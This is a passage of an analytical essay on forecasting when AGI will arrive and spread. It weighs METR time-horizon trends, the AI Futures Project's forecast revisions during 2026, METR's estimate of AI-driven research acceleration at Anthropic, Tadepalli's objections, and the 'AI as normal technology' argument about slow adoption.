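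Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is much messier than a test. He used data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that AI completed 80% of the time inside those companies. The horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would be only a year and a half behind. More importantly, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied, which would make the delay grow too. Four months is a short record, though, and a slope estimated from so few points can be unreliable, as Farmer and Lafond's formula shows.

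The task length required for AGI is also uncertain. At the current rate, models would go from tasks of 27 hours to tasks of a working month in about nine months, and to tasks of a working year in 22 months. Choosing between these two levels therefore shifts the forecast by only about a year, whereas the analogies in the invented example ranged over a century. Anyone who expects AGI to take decades has to argue that the trend will slow sharply or that it leaves out something essential.

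Some evidence suggests that it leaves something out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI by trial and error where a computer can check the answer, but this is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

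Forecasters are having trouble keeping up with AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in early 2026, Cotra withdrew her weeks-old forecast that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. She pointed out that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. In November METR measured 27 hours, which is close to the forecast she withdrew, but it had changed the tasks by then, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

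### A year of revisions

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in the year after it published a new model in December 2025. The first three rows of the table show the median date for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The November forecast is for a later milestone, AI systems that do research so well that a company would prefer them to a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

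| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | new model based on METR's time horizons |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | faster doubling of time horizons, impressive new models |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier | other methods gave similar dates |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

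In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months and Lifland cut his to 4.5, both based on the data. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the requirement to a third shortens the forecast by about 1.6 doublings, or six months, so a personal impression accounted for a noticeable part of the revision.

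In August, the AI Futures Project added two methods. One extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version of the coding-uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. On those estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and the automated coder arrives in spring 2028. If uplift in August was 1.2 instead, it takes 33 months.

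All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people had chosen the inputs for each method, and the group acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement was therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts.

The group's members also adjusted the model's results by judgment, as Muehlhauser recommends. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes, and was glad to have done the same with an earlier model. That model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone, while he had said 2030. In August, he thought the later date was the better forecast, but three months later his own forecast implied that even December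 2028 had been too late.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with the scenario they had published in 2025. They estimated that progress on the things they could measure was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to 75%.

### The November revision

The largest change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a result that had less than a 4% chance even under their most aggressive model. They then tried several extrapolations,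 most of which put the arrival of superhuman AI researchers between early 2027 and mid-2028.

Cotra similarly argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. METR acknowledged that much of it could be interpreted in more than one way.

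In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people revised their views too fast. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article, but now argues that extra computing power for experiments may explain much of the acceleration. By one published model, doubling the growth of that computing power would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no help from AI. A company whose researchers became more productive would want to give them more computing power, so Tadepalli expects that computing power and help from AI mattered about equally.

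He also doubts that AI makes each researcher seven times faster, a figure he had used himself to explain the acceleration. It would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team to keep the latest models rather than return to an older one. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The comparison is between different companies, and the OpenAI figure probably understates the total effect of AI because the researchers would still have had the older model.

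If Tadepalli is right about computing power, people with long timelines had less reason to be surprised by METR's result than it seemed. If a forecaster starts with even odds on a fast and a slow hypothesis, and thinks METR had a 40% chance of finding such an acceleration under the fast one and a 4% chance under the slow one, the result raises the probability of the fast hypothesis to 91%. If extra computing power raises the 4% to 20%, that probability rises only to 67%. The forecast should change substantially at once in either case, but readers who saw only the published evidence have good reason to end up nearer 67%.

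### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a prominent case for still relying on history in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply a small impact. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Methods can improve quickly while the other two take decades, because firms have to change how they work, as factory owners did before they gained much from electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also warn against reading too much into test scores, since a bar exam tests only a small part of what lawyers do.

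Some recent evidence fits this view. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study in which AI coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review all the code. This resembles what happened in factories that attached electric motors to their old shafting. After METR published its November results, Kapoor said he was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended tasks.

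One reply is that AI companies can use their own models as soon as they work. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 concerns a few companies that already have the computers, the programmers and strong reasons to adopt AI. They have no old factories to replace, so the delay that slowed the adoption of electricity doesn't apply to them. Another reply is that customers are already adopting AI quickly. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years by August 2026, though the group expected growth to slow. But rapid growth from a small base doesn't show how long the slowest industries will take, and electricity companies also grew long before most factories had changed.

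The argument from slow adoption can also apply to arrival. Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines often accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubt that this leads quickly to AI that matches top experts in everything. It might first need data from hospitals, factories and laboratories, which people can collect only as fast as those places operate. METR's report covers only AI research, so it gives someone with this view little reason to change their mind about the second step. Past technologies keep more weight there, although people would still have to choose which ones. (Hanson's growth modes, for example, point to a much faster economy.)

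A forecaster should therefore keep evidence about capability separate from evidence about adoption. Time horizons mainly bear on when AGI will arrive, while revenue and the review of AI-written code mainly bear on how fast AI will spread. Slow adoption is evidence against early arrival only if adoption would have been faster with AGI close. It might have been faster if firms are holding back because agents fail at messy work. If firms are holding back because of regulation or old habits, the likelihood ratio is close to one.

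The analogies also keep their weight for longer in a forecast of wide use, because nobody can measure how fast a technology spreads before it exists. In the invented example, a good trend left them with 14% of the weight in the forecast of arrival. If past technologies suggest that wide use will take another 20 years after arrival, the two people who expected arrival in 9.6 and 15.5 years would expect wide use in roughly 30 and 36. The longer arrival forecast exceeds the shorter by about 60%, but the gap for wide use is only about 20%, and most of each wide-use forecast comes from history.
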